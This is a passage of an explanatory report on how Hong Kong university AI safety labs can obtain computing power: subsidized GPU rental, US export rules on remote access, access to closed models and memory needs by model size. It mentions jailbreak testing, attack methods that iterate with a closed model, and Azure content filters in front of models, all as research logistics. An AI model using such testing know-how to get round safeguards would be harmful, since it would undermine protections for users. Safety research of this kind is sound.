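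The other recent upgrades are to storage and buildings. HKUST's slower storage system, which several clusters share, grew from 2.7 petabytes in early 2025 to 5.7 by July 2026, according to HKUST. PolyU moved its virtual machines to faster storage in 2025. Siu reported in *HKUST launches largest IT cooling system in HK* that HKUST also planned to complete an eight-story data center on campus in 2026. The building will give HKUST room for a larger cluster and will cool its servers by submerging them in liquid. HKUST already uses this method for HPC4, and it cuts the energy needed for cooling by more than 80 percent.

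## How do labs rent or borrow computing power inside Hong Kong?

A Hong Kong lab can rent Nvidia H800s from two government-backed providers, Cyberport and the Hong Kong Science and Technology Parks Corporation (HKSTP), or apply to Nvidia for free computing time. At the latest published prices, renting one H800 costs a university about HK$12,000 to HK$14,400 a month ($1,500 to $1,850). Both providers already have their chips in the city, so a lab that rents from them does not need a supplier to ship it controlled hardware.

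### Cyberport's AI Supercomputing Centre

Cyberport officially opened the center on December 9, 2024 (Media OutReach Newswire, 2024). The first phase provided 1,300 petaflops. By February 2026 the center had reached 3,000 petaflops, according to the Digital Policy Office (2026), the government department that oversees its subsidies. The technology minister, Sun Dong, gave the same figure in October (Sina, *香港創科局孙东：目標2032年香港算力增长逾30倍*, 2026).

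No count of the center's chips is public. An H800 performs roughly one petaflop with 16-bit numbers, so the first phase may have had about 1,300 of them, three times as many as HKUST's SuperPOD. If Cyberport calculated the center's capacity from the chip's "sparse" speed, the number would be only about 650. Asia Business Outlook reported in 2025 that Cyberport aims to reach 15,000 petaflops by 2030, partly in a new 60,000-square-foot data center. Some of the growth may come from Chinese chips that Cyberport has tested.

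Some legislators doubt that the center can meet demand in the coming years and have suggested building others. Officials replied that its capacity should be enough for the short to medium term, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council.

Reported use so far is high, but the figures are hard to compare. Marketing-Interactive's *Over 90% of Cyberport's AI supercomputing resources in use* (2025) refers only to computing power that Cyberport had already allocated, so it does not show how much was still free. *Supercomputing sparks AI innovation*, published by the government's Information Services Department in January 2026, put average use since the opening at nearly 80 percent. At that level, a lab could probably get a few cards fairly easily but might wait longer for a large block.

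### How the AI Subsidy Scheme works

Most universities that use the center do so through the AI Subsidy Scheme. The government set aside HK$3 billion (about $385 million) for the scheme, which runs from October 7, 2024 to October 6, 2027. It is open to all eight publicly funded universities, self-financing degree-awarding colleges, research centers, government departments, AI start-ups and companies in industries the government considers strategic.

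The scheme normally covers up to 70 percent of the list price, or up to 90 percent in exceptional cases, according to Cyberport's *Artificial Intelligence Subsidy Scheme*. The Information Services Department reported an average subsidy of 70 percent, which suggests that most successful applicants get the normal maximum.

At first, a project renting from Cyberport had to take at least one node of eight H800s for three months. The minimum is now one H800 for three months, and Cyberport has a separate form for groups that want one card or less. Cyberport's *Guide and Conditions for Applicants of the Artificial Intelligence Subsidy Scheme* (2024) sets the normal maximum at ten nodes (80 H800s) for 12 months. One account on HKUST's SuperPOD can use 96 H800s, but a Cyberport project would have sole use of its 80 for the whole year.

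To apply, a researcher emails Cyberport a form, a project proposal, the team's CVs and proof of funding. The proposal must include a timetable, a risk assessment and a justification for the computing power requested. Cyberport's staff check that the applicant is eligible and may ask for an interview. A government-appointed committee then decides how many chips to grant, for how long and at what subsidy. If the committee approves the project, the university signs an agreement within two weeks and pays for at least the first three months before getting access.

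The committee weighs four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Chance of success, expected results and social impact | 30% |
| Fit with Hong Kong's needs in technology and AI | 25% |
| The team's skills, finances and track record | 25% |
| Whether the project needs the computing power it requests | 20% |

AI safety is not a listed priority, though academic novelty and social benefit count. A safety group may struggle to promise the products, patents or market growth that the committee also considers. It should do better on the last criterion, because it can usually calculate how much memory and time an experiment needs.

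Cyberport monitors use after a project starts. If a project uses less than half of its allocation for three months in a row without a good reason, the committee can reduce or end the award. This could be awkward for safety researchers, who often run experiments for a week and then spend a month analyzing the results. Cyberport does not refund unused time, and it can claim back the subsidy if it ends an award.

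Researchers must also submit a final report, acknowledge the center in their publications and disclose any other funding for the same costs. Cyberport can reject or end a project on grounds of national security or public safety. It is unclear how this would apply to research that deliberately gets models to produce dangerous instructions.

The scheme is unlikely to run out of money before it ends. If each of the center's 3,000 petaflops corresponds to one H800, a 70 percent subsidy on all of its capacity for three years would cost about HK$3 billion, which is the scheme's whole budget. The center had less than half that capacity when it opened and has not been full since. The budget also pays for cybersecurity and promotion, but these would have to be very expensive to use up the remainder.

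In September 2026 the government announced another HK$1 billion for the scheme, according to the Information Services Department's *資助人工智能研發 成果轉化惠民* (2026). The department said the money would support cutting-edge research with high-end computing, and that the scheme would become more flexible. No extension beyond October 2027 is publicly known, so a doctoral student starting now cannot count on the subsidy for a whole degree.

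### Which projects have won support

By December 2025, Cyberport had received more than 30 applications and approved nearly 20 projects, one of its managers told China Daily (2025). Cyberport's *Successful Applications of the Artificial Intelligence Subsidy Scheme* (2026), which includes only applicants who agreed to disclosure, listed 30 approved applications by August 1, 2026. Twelve are from universities: five from PolyU, three each from HKU and CityU, and one from CUHK that combines two projects. None are from HKUST, perhaps because its researchers have the SuperPOD.

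Most of the university projects apply AI to medicine or science, such as protein design and cancer treatment. None is mainly about the safety of general-purpose language models. The closest are an HKU project to develop a "reliable and interpretable" model for medical reasoning and a PolyU project on safe and trustworthy AI for geographic data. The names of rejected applicants are not public, and safety groups may not have applied, so this does not show that the committee disfavors safety research.

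Cyberport lists the applications in the order it received them, and all 12 from universities are among the first 20. The last ten came from start-ups, other companies and government departments. Universities may have found the scheme less useful than they expected, or those with the greatest need may have applied early.

### Renting from the Science Park

HKSTP rents out H800s at the Science Park without requiring a research proposal or committee review. Research centers, companies and other organizations can subscribe, according to HKSTP's *About High-Performance Computing*. A customer opens an account, chooses a share of a server and can start as soon as the payment goes through. HKSTP asks for a business registration document, so a professor would probably have to arrange the account through the university.

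The Science Park rents out one H800 for HK$1,440 a day or HK$14,400 a month, and eight for HK$11,520 a day or HK$115,200 a month, according to *AI Subsidy Scheme provided by Cyberport and Science Park*, PolyU's guide for its researchers. HKSTP's November 2024 brochure, *High Performance Computing as a Service*, lists the same prices.

Over a 30-day month, the monthly price works out to HK$20 per GPU-hour, compared with HK$60 for a single day, so a month costs as much as ten days at the daily rate. Both prices are far above the HK$2.2 per GPU-hour that PolyU charges its own researchers for older GPUs on campus.

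HKSTP also offers seven extra days with each monthly subscription and a free one-month trial of an eighth of a card. These offers are for companies that are in its programs or rent its premises, so a university lab generally would not qualify, although a professor's start-up might.

### What a three-month project costs

Cyberport's *AISS Technical Specifications* (2024) lists a node of eight H800s at HK$320,000 a month, nearly three times the Science Park's price for the same number of chips. A 70 percent subsidy lowers Cyberport's price to HK$96,000, about 17 percent less than the Science Park's.

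In June 2025, Cyberport announced a special offer for Hong Kong institutions that could suit groups with small budgets. Prices started at HK$1,800 a month for an eighth of an H800 GPU, and institutions could subscribe to up to a full card for one to three months. It is not clear whether this offer is still open or has become part of the newer form for small requests.

In a typical safety project, a lab might take an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, train a defense with LoRA and test it against jailbreaks. One H800 would be enough for most of this. If the lab also wanted to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, it would need several cards, because full fine-tuning takes more memory.

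The General Research Fund is the main public source of money for such a project. Its grants are commonly around HK$1 million for up to three years, and much of that goes on staff. The table compares the cost of three months of computing with a grant of that size, assuming that Cyberport charges an eighth of its node price for one card.

| Option | Three months (HK$) | Share of a HK$1 million grant |
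|---|---|---|
| Cyberport 2025 offer, one-eighth of an H800 | 5,400 | 0.5% |
| Cyberport, one H800, 70% subsidy | 36,000 | 4% |
| Science Park, one H800 | 43,200 | 4% |
| Cyberport, eight H800s, 70% subsidy | 288,000 | 29% |
| Science Park, eight H800s | 345,600 | 35% |
| Cyberport, eight H800s, no subsidy | 960,000 | 96% |

Almost any funded group can afford to rent one card. Eight cards for three months would use most of a year's share of the grant, so few groups could pay for both the cards and a research assistant. A group can reduce the cost by renting eight cards only when it needs them. At the Science Park, one card for three months plus eight for five days would cost HK$100,800, about a tenth of the grant.

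Cash flow may also be a problem. PolyU tells successful applicants to expect to pay HK$320,000 upfront for a Cyberport node, which is slightly more than three months of use should cost after the subsidy.

Storage can add to the bill. A Cyberport node comes with 5 terabytes of fast storage and 10 of slower storage. Cyberport's *AISC Service Catalogue* (2026) lists each additional terabyte of fast storage at HK$2,500 a month. A group keeping 8 terabytes of recorded activations in fast storage would pay HK$7,500 a month for the extra three. At the Science Park, which charges HK$100 per terabyte, a group renting eight cards would pay about HK$400.

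### What researchers can and cannot do at Cyberport

PolyU's guide also describes strict technical limits on Cyberport's system. The machines have no internet connection by default. Researchers log in through a web portal from network addresses Cyberport has approved, and they cannot use SSH, the standard way to control a remote computer. They can ask for access to a particular website, but Cyberport decides case by case and caps these transfers at 20 gigabytes in total.

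To use a model, researchers have to download it elsewhere and upload it through the portal, where Cyberport scans each file for viruses. Each file can be up to 50 gigabytes, which is enough for most open-weight models because developers usually split large ones into smaller files. Anyone with a larger file has to arrange to bring it to Cyberport in person.

Researchers also cannot install software in the usual way, because Cyberport does not give them administrator rights. PolyU recommends putting all the programs they need into a container (a package that runs the same way on any suitable machine), testing it on their own computers and then uploading it. Even a small change can mean uploading the container again, and safety researchers who study a model's internals may change their code many times a day. PolyU warns that the platform is not meant for debugging.

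The internet restriction rules out some common experiments. Many researchers use a closed model, such as one from OpenAI, to judge whether another model's answer is harmful. At Cyberport they would have to export the answers and judge them elsewhere, or use an open-weight model as the judge inside the system. Exporting works for a simple test, since a few thousand answers take up little space. But some jailbreak methods need a live connection because they use a closed model to improve each attack based on the previous answer.

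The isolation could help research on AI agents that write and run their own code, because an agent that misbehaved could not easily reach the internet. But such tests would be harder to set up without administrator rights.

The smallest plan, an eighth of a card, has 10 gigabytes of GPU memory, which is too little for a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits but enough at 4 bits. A researcher who wants to upload a private container needs at least a quarter of a card, at HK$3,600 a month. To run jobs through the Slurm scheduler, a group has to rent a full node.

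The Science Park's computing service is easier to use than Cyberport's. HKSTP allows SSH access and data transfers over the internet, so researchers can work much as they would on a campus server. For a small safety project, this convenience may matter more than Cyberport's slightly lower price. Cyberport makes more sense for a long training run that the group has already tested elsewhere.

### Nvidia's academic grants

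Nvidia gives academics free computing time and sometimes hardware. PolyU's *AI Academic Grant Program provided by NVIDIA* describes awards of up to 32,000 hours on A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory, with at most eight in use at once. Only full-time academic staff can apply, so postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students have to go through their supervisors.

One of the program's three topics, "Generative AI Alignment and Inference", covers ways of customizing, improving and running generative models. This is broader than safety research but could include work on jailbreak defenses. Proposals can be up to three pages long, excluding appendices. Nvidia accepts proposals every quarter, usually decides within three months of the deadline and gives each applicant at most one award a year.

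The GPU-hours expire after six months. Eight A100s running nonstop would take about five and a half months to use all 32,000, so a lab would have to keep them busy more than 90 percent of the time. Few groups could do that without preparing their experiments before the award began.

The A100 has about a third of the H800's TPP, so the full award is equivalent to roughly 10,000 H800-hours. Renting that much time at the Science Park's monthly rate would cost about HK$200,000, a fifth of a typical research grant. A safety group with a good proposal therefore has little to lose by applying, but it cannot plan a doctoral project around the award because it may not receive it.

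Nvidia also offers hardware, including up to four RTX Pro 6000 workstation cards, and PolyU tells its staff that Nvidia would ship the hardware to the university. US controls apply to gifts as well as sales. The ordinary RTX Pro 6000 would probably need a license or an exception to enter Hong Kong, since Nvidia made a separate version, the RTX Pro 6000D, for China. No such delivery to a Hong Kong university is publicly known. The computing time may come from chips outside Hong Kong, in which case the lab would depend on the rules for remote access.

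### Should the city share its chips or give researchers their own?

The government is also setting up the Hong Kong AI Research and Development Institute (AIRDI), with HK$1 billion in funding separate from the subsidy scheme. AIRDI formed its board in March 2026 and was due to start work in the second half of the year, according to the Digital Policy Office. Its job is to connect universities, government and industry, and to turn research into products.

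AIRDI plans to manage its computing power centrally. In July 2025, Sun defended this plan against the argument that researchers would be easier to recruit if they had their own GPUs (Li, 2025, *Hong Kong's AI institute plans centralized approach to computing resources*). The additional HK$1 billion for the subsidy scheme is partly meant to support AIRDI, so the institute's approach could also affect university researchers.

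The main argument for central management is that it reduces waste. If ten labs each own a server with eight GPUs and use it 40 percent of the time, 48 of the 80 GPUs are idle on average. A shared cluster of 50 could do the same work most of the time, and one lab could occasionally use far more than eight. Sharing is especially attractive in Hong Kong because advanced chips are hard to replace there. A central buyer's larger order might also justify the work of applying for a US license.

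Still, researchers have good reasons to want their own machines. A scientist choosing between Hong Kong and a foreign university may care less about the city's total petaflops than about having eight GPUs available every day. Someone studying a model's internals needs to try an idea, see the result and change the code within minutes, which is difficult with a queue or Cyberport's upload process. Researchers with their own chips can also pursue unfashionable questions without persuading a committee that their work fits the city's industrial priorities. A lab would also have fewer users to document for a US license than a shared center would.

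The two approaches can be combined, as they are on the SuperPOD's reserved nodes. AIRDI could guarantee each group a few GPUs for daily work and pool the rest for large training runs. This would probably suit safety research better than a fully central system, since most experiments need only a few chips but many rounds of trial and error.

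## Can Hong Kong labs use chips and closed models abroad?

As of December 2026, a Hong Kong university lab can probably still rent advanced chips in data centers outside China. A US rule in force since November 19 restricts such rentals, but only above an amount of computing power that no university lab is likely to need. The rule doesn't make clear whether BIS will add together the computing power rented by all of a data center's Chinese customers, and a lab could lose access if it does. Closed models are harder to reach because of their sellers' policies. In 2025 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepted customers in Hong Kong directly, and university staff reached OpenAI's models mainly through Microsoft.

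### Why renting a chip was not an export

Under BIS's rules, an export generally requires goods, software or technology to move from the United States to another country or to a foreign person. A researcher in Hong Kong who rents a GPU in Tokyo sends instructions and receives results, while the chip stays in Tokyo.

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about its rules, concluding that the EAR do not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly concluded that foreigners could use programs on American servers without a license as long as they could not download the software and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

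After October 2022, a supplier needed a license to send one A100 to the University of Hong Kong, but the university could rent a hundred of them in Singapore without a license. Renting had some limits. In May 2025, for example, BIS warned cloud companies that they might need a license if they knew a customer from a D:5 country would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

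### Which GPUs the large American clouds offer

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each have a cloud region (a group of data centers that customers can select by location) in Hong Kong. In 2025, Amazon and Google both listed Nvidia's T4, a small data-center card from 2018, in their Hong Kong regions. The T4 has a TPP of about 1,040, well below the thresholds in entry 3A090. It has 16 gigabytes of memory, barely enough to hold a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, and like the V100, it lacks hardware for bfloat16. Even an American cloud company would need a license to install H100s in Hong Kong.

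The same companies offered A100s, H100s and H200s in other regions, including some in Japan, Singapore and the United States. A customer in Hong Kong could select one of those regions, although new accounts usually have to ask for permission to use large GPUs and may wait for capacity.

For short jobs, a foreign cloud can cost less than renting in Hong Kong. An H100 rented for roughly $2 to $4 an hour in 2025, depending on the provider. At $3 an hour, renting eight for five days would cost $2,880, or about HK$22,500, compared with HK$57,600 for eight H800s at the Science Park's daily rate. Unlike Cyberport, foreign clouds also usually give customers administrator rights and an open internet connection.

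### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new rule requires suppliers to get a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule still does not treat renting computing power as an export.

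The restrictions depend on where the customer is headquartered, regardless of where the data center is. BIS wrote the rule for data centers "wherever located", although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the restrictions as applying to data centers in countries under a US arms embargo. A provider in Finland with Chinese customers could therefore need a license. Where the user logs in does not matter either, so a professor who uses a Hong Kong university account from London is still using that university's allocation.

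The chip's supplier or the data center's operator has to apply for the license, so a lab that rents the chips depends on the provider's decision. BIS will review applications case by case. According to Morrison Foerster, an operator may also need a license if it starts serving such customers after its chips arrive, even if it had no part in the original sale. The rule also covers indirect access, so customers who rent through a reseller count too.

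Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which suggests BIS would mainly punish them by cutting off new chips. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, but has no exemption for universities or safety research. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could then revise the rule.

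The control on remote access does not appear to cover data centers in the United States, because chips that stay there have not been exported and BIS's summary of the rule refers to "overseas data centers". American cloud companies get no general exemption for their data centers abroad. The exemption for American-owned companies in Singapore, Malaysia and the three other newly restricted countries covers shipping chips there, but not remote access to them.

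### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 759.5

A data center therefore crosses the threshold with its 760th H100, or 95 ordinary servers with eight chips each. The number is the same for the H200 and H800, which have the same TPP. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so 334 chips are enough. As chips get faster, fewer of them will be enough to cross the same threshold.

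The table compares the threshold with amounts that a university might use.

| Chips | Total TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 15,800 | 0.1% |
| One server with eight H100s | 126,400 | 1% |
| 64 H100s | 1.0 million | 8% |
| 80 H800s, the normal maximum for a subsidized Cyberport project | 1.3 million | 11% |
| All 440 H800s in HKUST's SuperPOD | 7.0 million | 58% |
| 760 H100s | 12.0 million | 100% |

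760 H800s would cost about HK$10.9 million a month at the Science Park's monthly rate, roughly ten times what a typical research grant provides for a whole project, so a university would be unlikely to cross the threshold on its own.

The threshold is fairly low for a company. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million H800-hours to train V3, its leading model at the end of 2024. A customer renting 759 H800s, just under the threshold, would need about five months to do that much computing. The largest American developers were already using many times more for their best models.

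### Does a university count as a company?

BIS calls the customers "companies" in its summary of the rule, but in the background section it describes the same control as applying to "an entity headquartered in" one of the listed places. Of the law firms, Morrison Foerster writes "companies" and Wiley writes "an entity".

A public university is an entity, the word BIS already uses for the mainland universities on its Entity List, although in ordinary English it is not a company. The rule's purpose also favors the broader reading, since BIS wants to keep powerful models from supporting Chinese military and intelligence work, and some Chinese universities do such work. If only companies counted, a mainland university with a large defense program could rent any number of chips.

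BIS has not answered this question, but a cautious provider will probably treat all eight of Hong Kong's publicly funded universities as covered. The same should not apply to an overseas university with a branch in Hong Kong, because its headquarters are elsewhere.

### Does BIS count each customer or all of them together?

How BIS counts customers matters more for a small lab. If BIS counts each customer separately, a lab renting eight H100s uses 1 percent of its own limit, regardless of what others rent. If BIS counts all customers from D:5 countries and Macau together, the lab shares one limit with every Chinese company in the data center.

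Some of the wording supports counting each customer's chips separately. BIS describes a data center that gives a significant volume of computing power to "an entity", in the singular, and Wiley describes the threshold the same way. The word "aggregate" in "aggregate TPP" could mean adding up the chips that one customer uses.

Other wording suggests a combined count. Elsewhere BIS refers to significant volumes supplied to "companies", and Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as a total for a data center or a group of linked ones. The firm suggests that operators consider keeping the computing power they sell to customers from D:5 countries and Macau separate from what they sell to everyone else, which makes most sense if those customers share a limit. It also lists the threshold and how to calculate the total as key issues for companies to raise in their comments, so neither appears to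 be settled.

Under a combined count, 94 labs could each rent eight H100s in the same data center without crossing the threshold, but a 95th would cross it by bringing the total to 12,008,000. More realistically, one Chinese internet company might cross the threshold alone by renting 1,000 H100s. The operator would then have to get a license, limit its total sales to such customers or stop serving them. A lab paying a few thousand dollars could lose its account because checking who owns it would cost the operator more than the lab's business is worth.

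Linked data centers make this more likely. The rule counts sites together if they share resources, balance work among themselves and copy data as a unified whole. Large cloud companies connect many of their sites, so they could reach 760 H100s across several countries. They also have lawyers to apply for licenses, and more reason to apply than a small provider has.

Even under a separate count, a provider has to know who its customers are. Overseas data centers that serve companies in China and other listed countries must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A public university can easily prove its identity, but it may find it harder to list every student and visiting scholar who will use the account.

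No Hong Kong university is publicly known to have lost access to a foreign cloud because of the rule. The 90-day period has not ended, so providers may not have decided yet.

### Could the rule affect data centers in Hong Kong?

The rule could also cover Cyberport's computing center. If each of the center's 3,000 petaflops corresponds to one H800, the center has about 47 million TPP, four times the threshold. Cyberport would probably exceed the threshold if BIS counts all the center's chips together, unless much of the capacity comes from Chinese chips that BIS does not count. It probably would not if BIS counts each project separately, because even a project with 80 H800s is far below the threshold.

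The effect would be small at first. Cyberport already needs a US license for any new Nvidia data-center chip, and the November rule has no provision for removing the chips Cyberport already has. But if BIS decided that Cyberport had ignored the 90-day deadline, it could refuse its later license applications, including any for H200s.

HKUST's SuperPOD is below the threshold under either method. If HKUST replaced its 440 H800s with 440 B200s, the total would be about 15.8 million TPP. HKUST would need a license for the B200s anyway, and BIS would presumably refuse it.

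### The case for the rule

Supporters argue that the rule treats renting and owning more consistently. Before November, a Chinese company needed a US license to fill its own data center in Malaysia with H100s, but not to rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipments.

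The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provided Chinese companies with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. US authorities are investigating whether it also diverted Nvidia chips to China. Such diversion was already illegal before November, so the case is evidence of poor enforcement as much as of a gap in the law. But the same companies can handle both rented and smuggled chips, so requiring data centers to identify their customers could help investigators with both.

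A threshold also lets BIS concentrate on customers who could train a powerful model, which someone renting eight GPUs to study jailbreaks could not do. If BIS counts each customer separately, the rule would restrict almost no academic work.

### The case against it

One complaint is about how the government made the rule. BIS issued it without first asking for public comments, as the Export Control Reform Act allows. The agency also stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had never seen that before. Asking for comments first might have clarified whether universities count and how to add up the customers.

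Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data center projects significant "but contestable". Data center operators that had relied on the 2009 opinion could now worry about deals they had considered lawful. BIS's May 2026 guidance let genuine operators keep using their chips, but it also pointed exporters to the procedure for reporting their own violations. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes this as a possible sign of stricter enforcement.

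The rule is also expensive for cloud companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to a summary on the news site AIAIAI.FYI (*SemiAnalysis*, 2026). The figure covers little more than two weeks, and some of the delayed business may go ahead once providers have licenses. SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese developers may train their models in China and use foreign data centers mainly to run them. If so, the rule would move some training to China, where the United States has less influence.

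China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS announced the rule, EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports. The ministry objects to unilateral US action.

Academic users object more narrowly that counting customers together would restrict a safety lab because of what unrelated companies rent, even though BIS justifies the rule by the danger of militaries using advanced models. BIS could fix this by exempting small customers or stating that each customer has its own limit. Universities can ask for either change before January 19.

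### What happened to the Remote Access Security Act?

Congress has been considering a broader approach. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025. He argued that controls on physical exports still let China use American technology through the cloud. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by a large majority.

The act would add remote access to the Export Control Reform Act, so BIS could require a license to use a chip over a network. The November rule applies to a data center only through the chips shipped or transferred to it. Under the act, BIS could also regulate Chinese customers of data centers inside the United States. BIS would have to write rules under the act before anything was banned.

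The Senate is not known to have voted on the bill as of early December 2026. Senators have been working on other proposals, including one that would let Congress review licenses for chip sales to China. The bill will lapse if it has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. An earlier version lapsed this way after passing the House in September 2024. The November rule may have made the bill seem less urgent, although a future administration could undo the rule more easily than a law.

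### Which closed models can Hong Kong researchers use?

In 2025 Hong Kong was not on OpenAI's list of supported countries and territories for ChatGPT or for its API, which lets a researcher's program send prompts automatically. OpenAI started blocking API traffic from unsupported places in July 2024 and warns that it may suspend accounts used there.

Anthropic did not include Hong Kong among Claude's supported regions in 2025 either. That September it also excluded organizations anywhere that were more than 50 percent owned by companies headquartered in unsupported regions such as China. Hong Kong's public universities have no such owner, but they are based in an unsupported region.

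In 2025 Google left Hong Kong off the list of places where the Gemini API, its service for individual developers, was available. But Vertex AI, its service for cloud customers, included a Hong Kong location for Gemini. A university with a Google Cloud contract could therefore have access that a student with a personal account lacked. Companies change these lists often, so a lab should check the current version before planning a study.

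These exclusions are company policies. The export regulations do not generally require a license for someone in Hong Kong to send prompts to a model on an American server, because the user receives an answer and not the model's weights. In the November rule, BIS also removed a Biden-era control on the weights of advanced closed models, which the government had never enforced. The companies could admit Hong Kong universities without any change to the chip rules, and a license to buy H200s would not entitle a lab to an Anthropic account.

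The November rule could still matter indirectly, because a data center abroad that runs a closed model for a Hong Kong customer arguably gives that customer computing power. BIS has not explained how it would count that computing power. One university's prompts would use very little, but if BIS used a combined count, the provider might have to include them.

### Access through Microsoft and campus services

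Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud under its own contracts. It kept the service open to eligible business customers in Hong Kong after OpenAI started blocking direct traffic. HKUST launched a campus chatbot using Azure in June 2023, and HKU introduced one later that year. Some universities also give researchers access to an Azure API and charge by the token.

A chatbot with a monthly allowance is enough to try a few prompts, but a systematic test requires the API. Suppose a lab has 520 harmful requests, translates them into three languages and sends each version five times, for a total of 7,800 prompts. If each answer has 500 tokens and the model costs $10 per million tokens, the answers cost about $39. Most labs could easily afford that, so permission to use the model is usually a bigger obstacle than money.

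### How this limits black-box testing

Hong Kong labs can test fewer of the main closed models than labs in the United States or Singapore can. Papers on jailbreaks often compare models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A lab with only an Azure account can test OpenAI's models but cannot tell whether its attack or defense also works on Claude. If the model company's terms allow it, a coauthor at an overseas university may run that part of the study through their own account, but the Hong Kong group then cannot check the results itself.

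Azure's filters make it harder for a lab to test how a model handles harmful requests. Microsoft screens prompts and answers for harmful content with programs separate from the model. Suppose a lab sends 1,000 harmful requests, the filter stops 700, and the model refuses 250 of the other 300. The whole system stopped 95 percent of the requests, but the model refused only 83 percent of those that reached it. The lab cannot tell how the model would have handled the 700. Azure reports a blocked prompt as an error, so researchers can count the two kinds of refusal separately. Some customers can apply to Microsoft to have the filters relaxed.

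Sending thousands of harmful prompts can also look like abuse. If Microsoft suspended an account shared by a whole university, other departments would lose service too. A safety group should therefore clear its plans with the university and Microsoft before starting, which takes time and gives the university's computing office a say in what the group can test.

An OpenAI model on Azure may also behave differently from ChatGPT. OpenAI adds its own instructions, tools and safety checks to ChatGPT, and sometimes releases new models there before Microsoft offers them. A Hong Kong lab can test how an OpenAI model responds through Azure, but the results may not hold for ChatGPT.

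## What sizes of model can Hong Kong safety labs work with?

A Hong Kong lab with one server of eight 80-gigabyte GPUs can run open-weight models with up to about 300 billion parameters, but it can fully fine-tune only models with up to roughly 10 to 20 billion. The largest job that HKUST normally permits on its SuperPOD raises the fine-tuning limit to between 120 and 240 billion. Of three HKUST-led safety projects from 2025, two trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on eight GPUs. The third, which was government-funded, fine-tuned a model with 685 billion.

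### How much memory a model needs

A model stored at 16-bit precision takes up 2 bytes per parameter, so the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes and fit on one 80-gigabyte card. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes and needs two of these cards.

A running model also caches some numbers for every token in a conversation so that it doesn't have to recompute them. For Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, this cache takes up about 0.33 megabytes per token. Two 80-gigabyte cards have 20 gigabytes left after loading the weights, enough for about 60,000 tokens. A lab could run 60 conversations of 1,000 tokens at once, but it would need a third card to use the model's full context of 128,000 tokens.

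*Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (2026) used one H100 for Llama 3.1 8B and two for Llama 3.3 70B, as this arithmetic suggests. It used eight for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, although three could have held the weights at 16 bits. Extra cards leave more room for the cache and can produce answers faster.

Full fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes per parameter with Adam, the usual optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the parameters). The weight and its gradient take up 2 bytes each. Adam adds a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages, at 4 bytes each:

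2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16

A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 128 gigabytes, and one with 70 billion needs 1,120. The intermediate results from each pass through the model take up additional memory, depending on how much text the program processes at once. The program can discard most of these results and recompute them when needed, which saves memory but adds about a third to the computation.

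With LoRA, only the small set of added weights needs gradients and running averages. If that set is 1 percent of the size of a 70-billion-parameter model, it takes up about 11 gigabytes, on top of the 140 gigabytes for the original weights. Storing the original weights at 4 bits cuts the 140 gigabytes to 35, so the whole job can fit on one card. Rounding the weights this heavily can change a model's behavior slightly, so a lab that measures small differences in refusal rates has to check that the rounding did not cause them.

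The best open-weight models are now much larger than 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek's V4 series has a Pro version with 1.6 trillion and a Flash version with 284 billion, according to EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*. Models like these use only some of their parameters for each token, which saves computation, but the GPUs still have to hold all of them in memory.

The table gives the minimum memory for each model size, with the number of 80-gigabyte cards in brackets. The figures leave out the cache and the intermediate results, and are based on the assumption that LoRA adds 1 percent to the number of parameters.

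| Parameters | Run at 16 bits | Run at 4 bits | LoRA at 16 bits | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB (1) | 4 GB (1) | 17 GB (1) | 128 GB (2) |
| 70 billion | 140 GB (2) | 35 GB (1) | 151 GB (2) | 1,120 GB (14) |
| 284 billion (DeepSeek-V4 Flash) | 568 GB (8) | 142 GB (2) | 613 GB (8) | 4,544 GB (57) |
| 1.6 trillion (DeepSeek-V4 Pro) | 3,200 GB (40) | 800 GB (10) | 3,456 GB (44) | 25,600 GB (320) |

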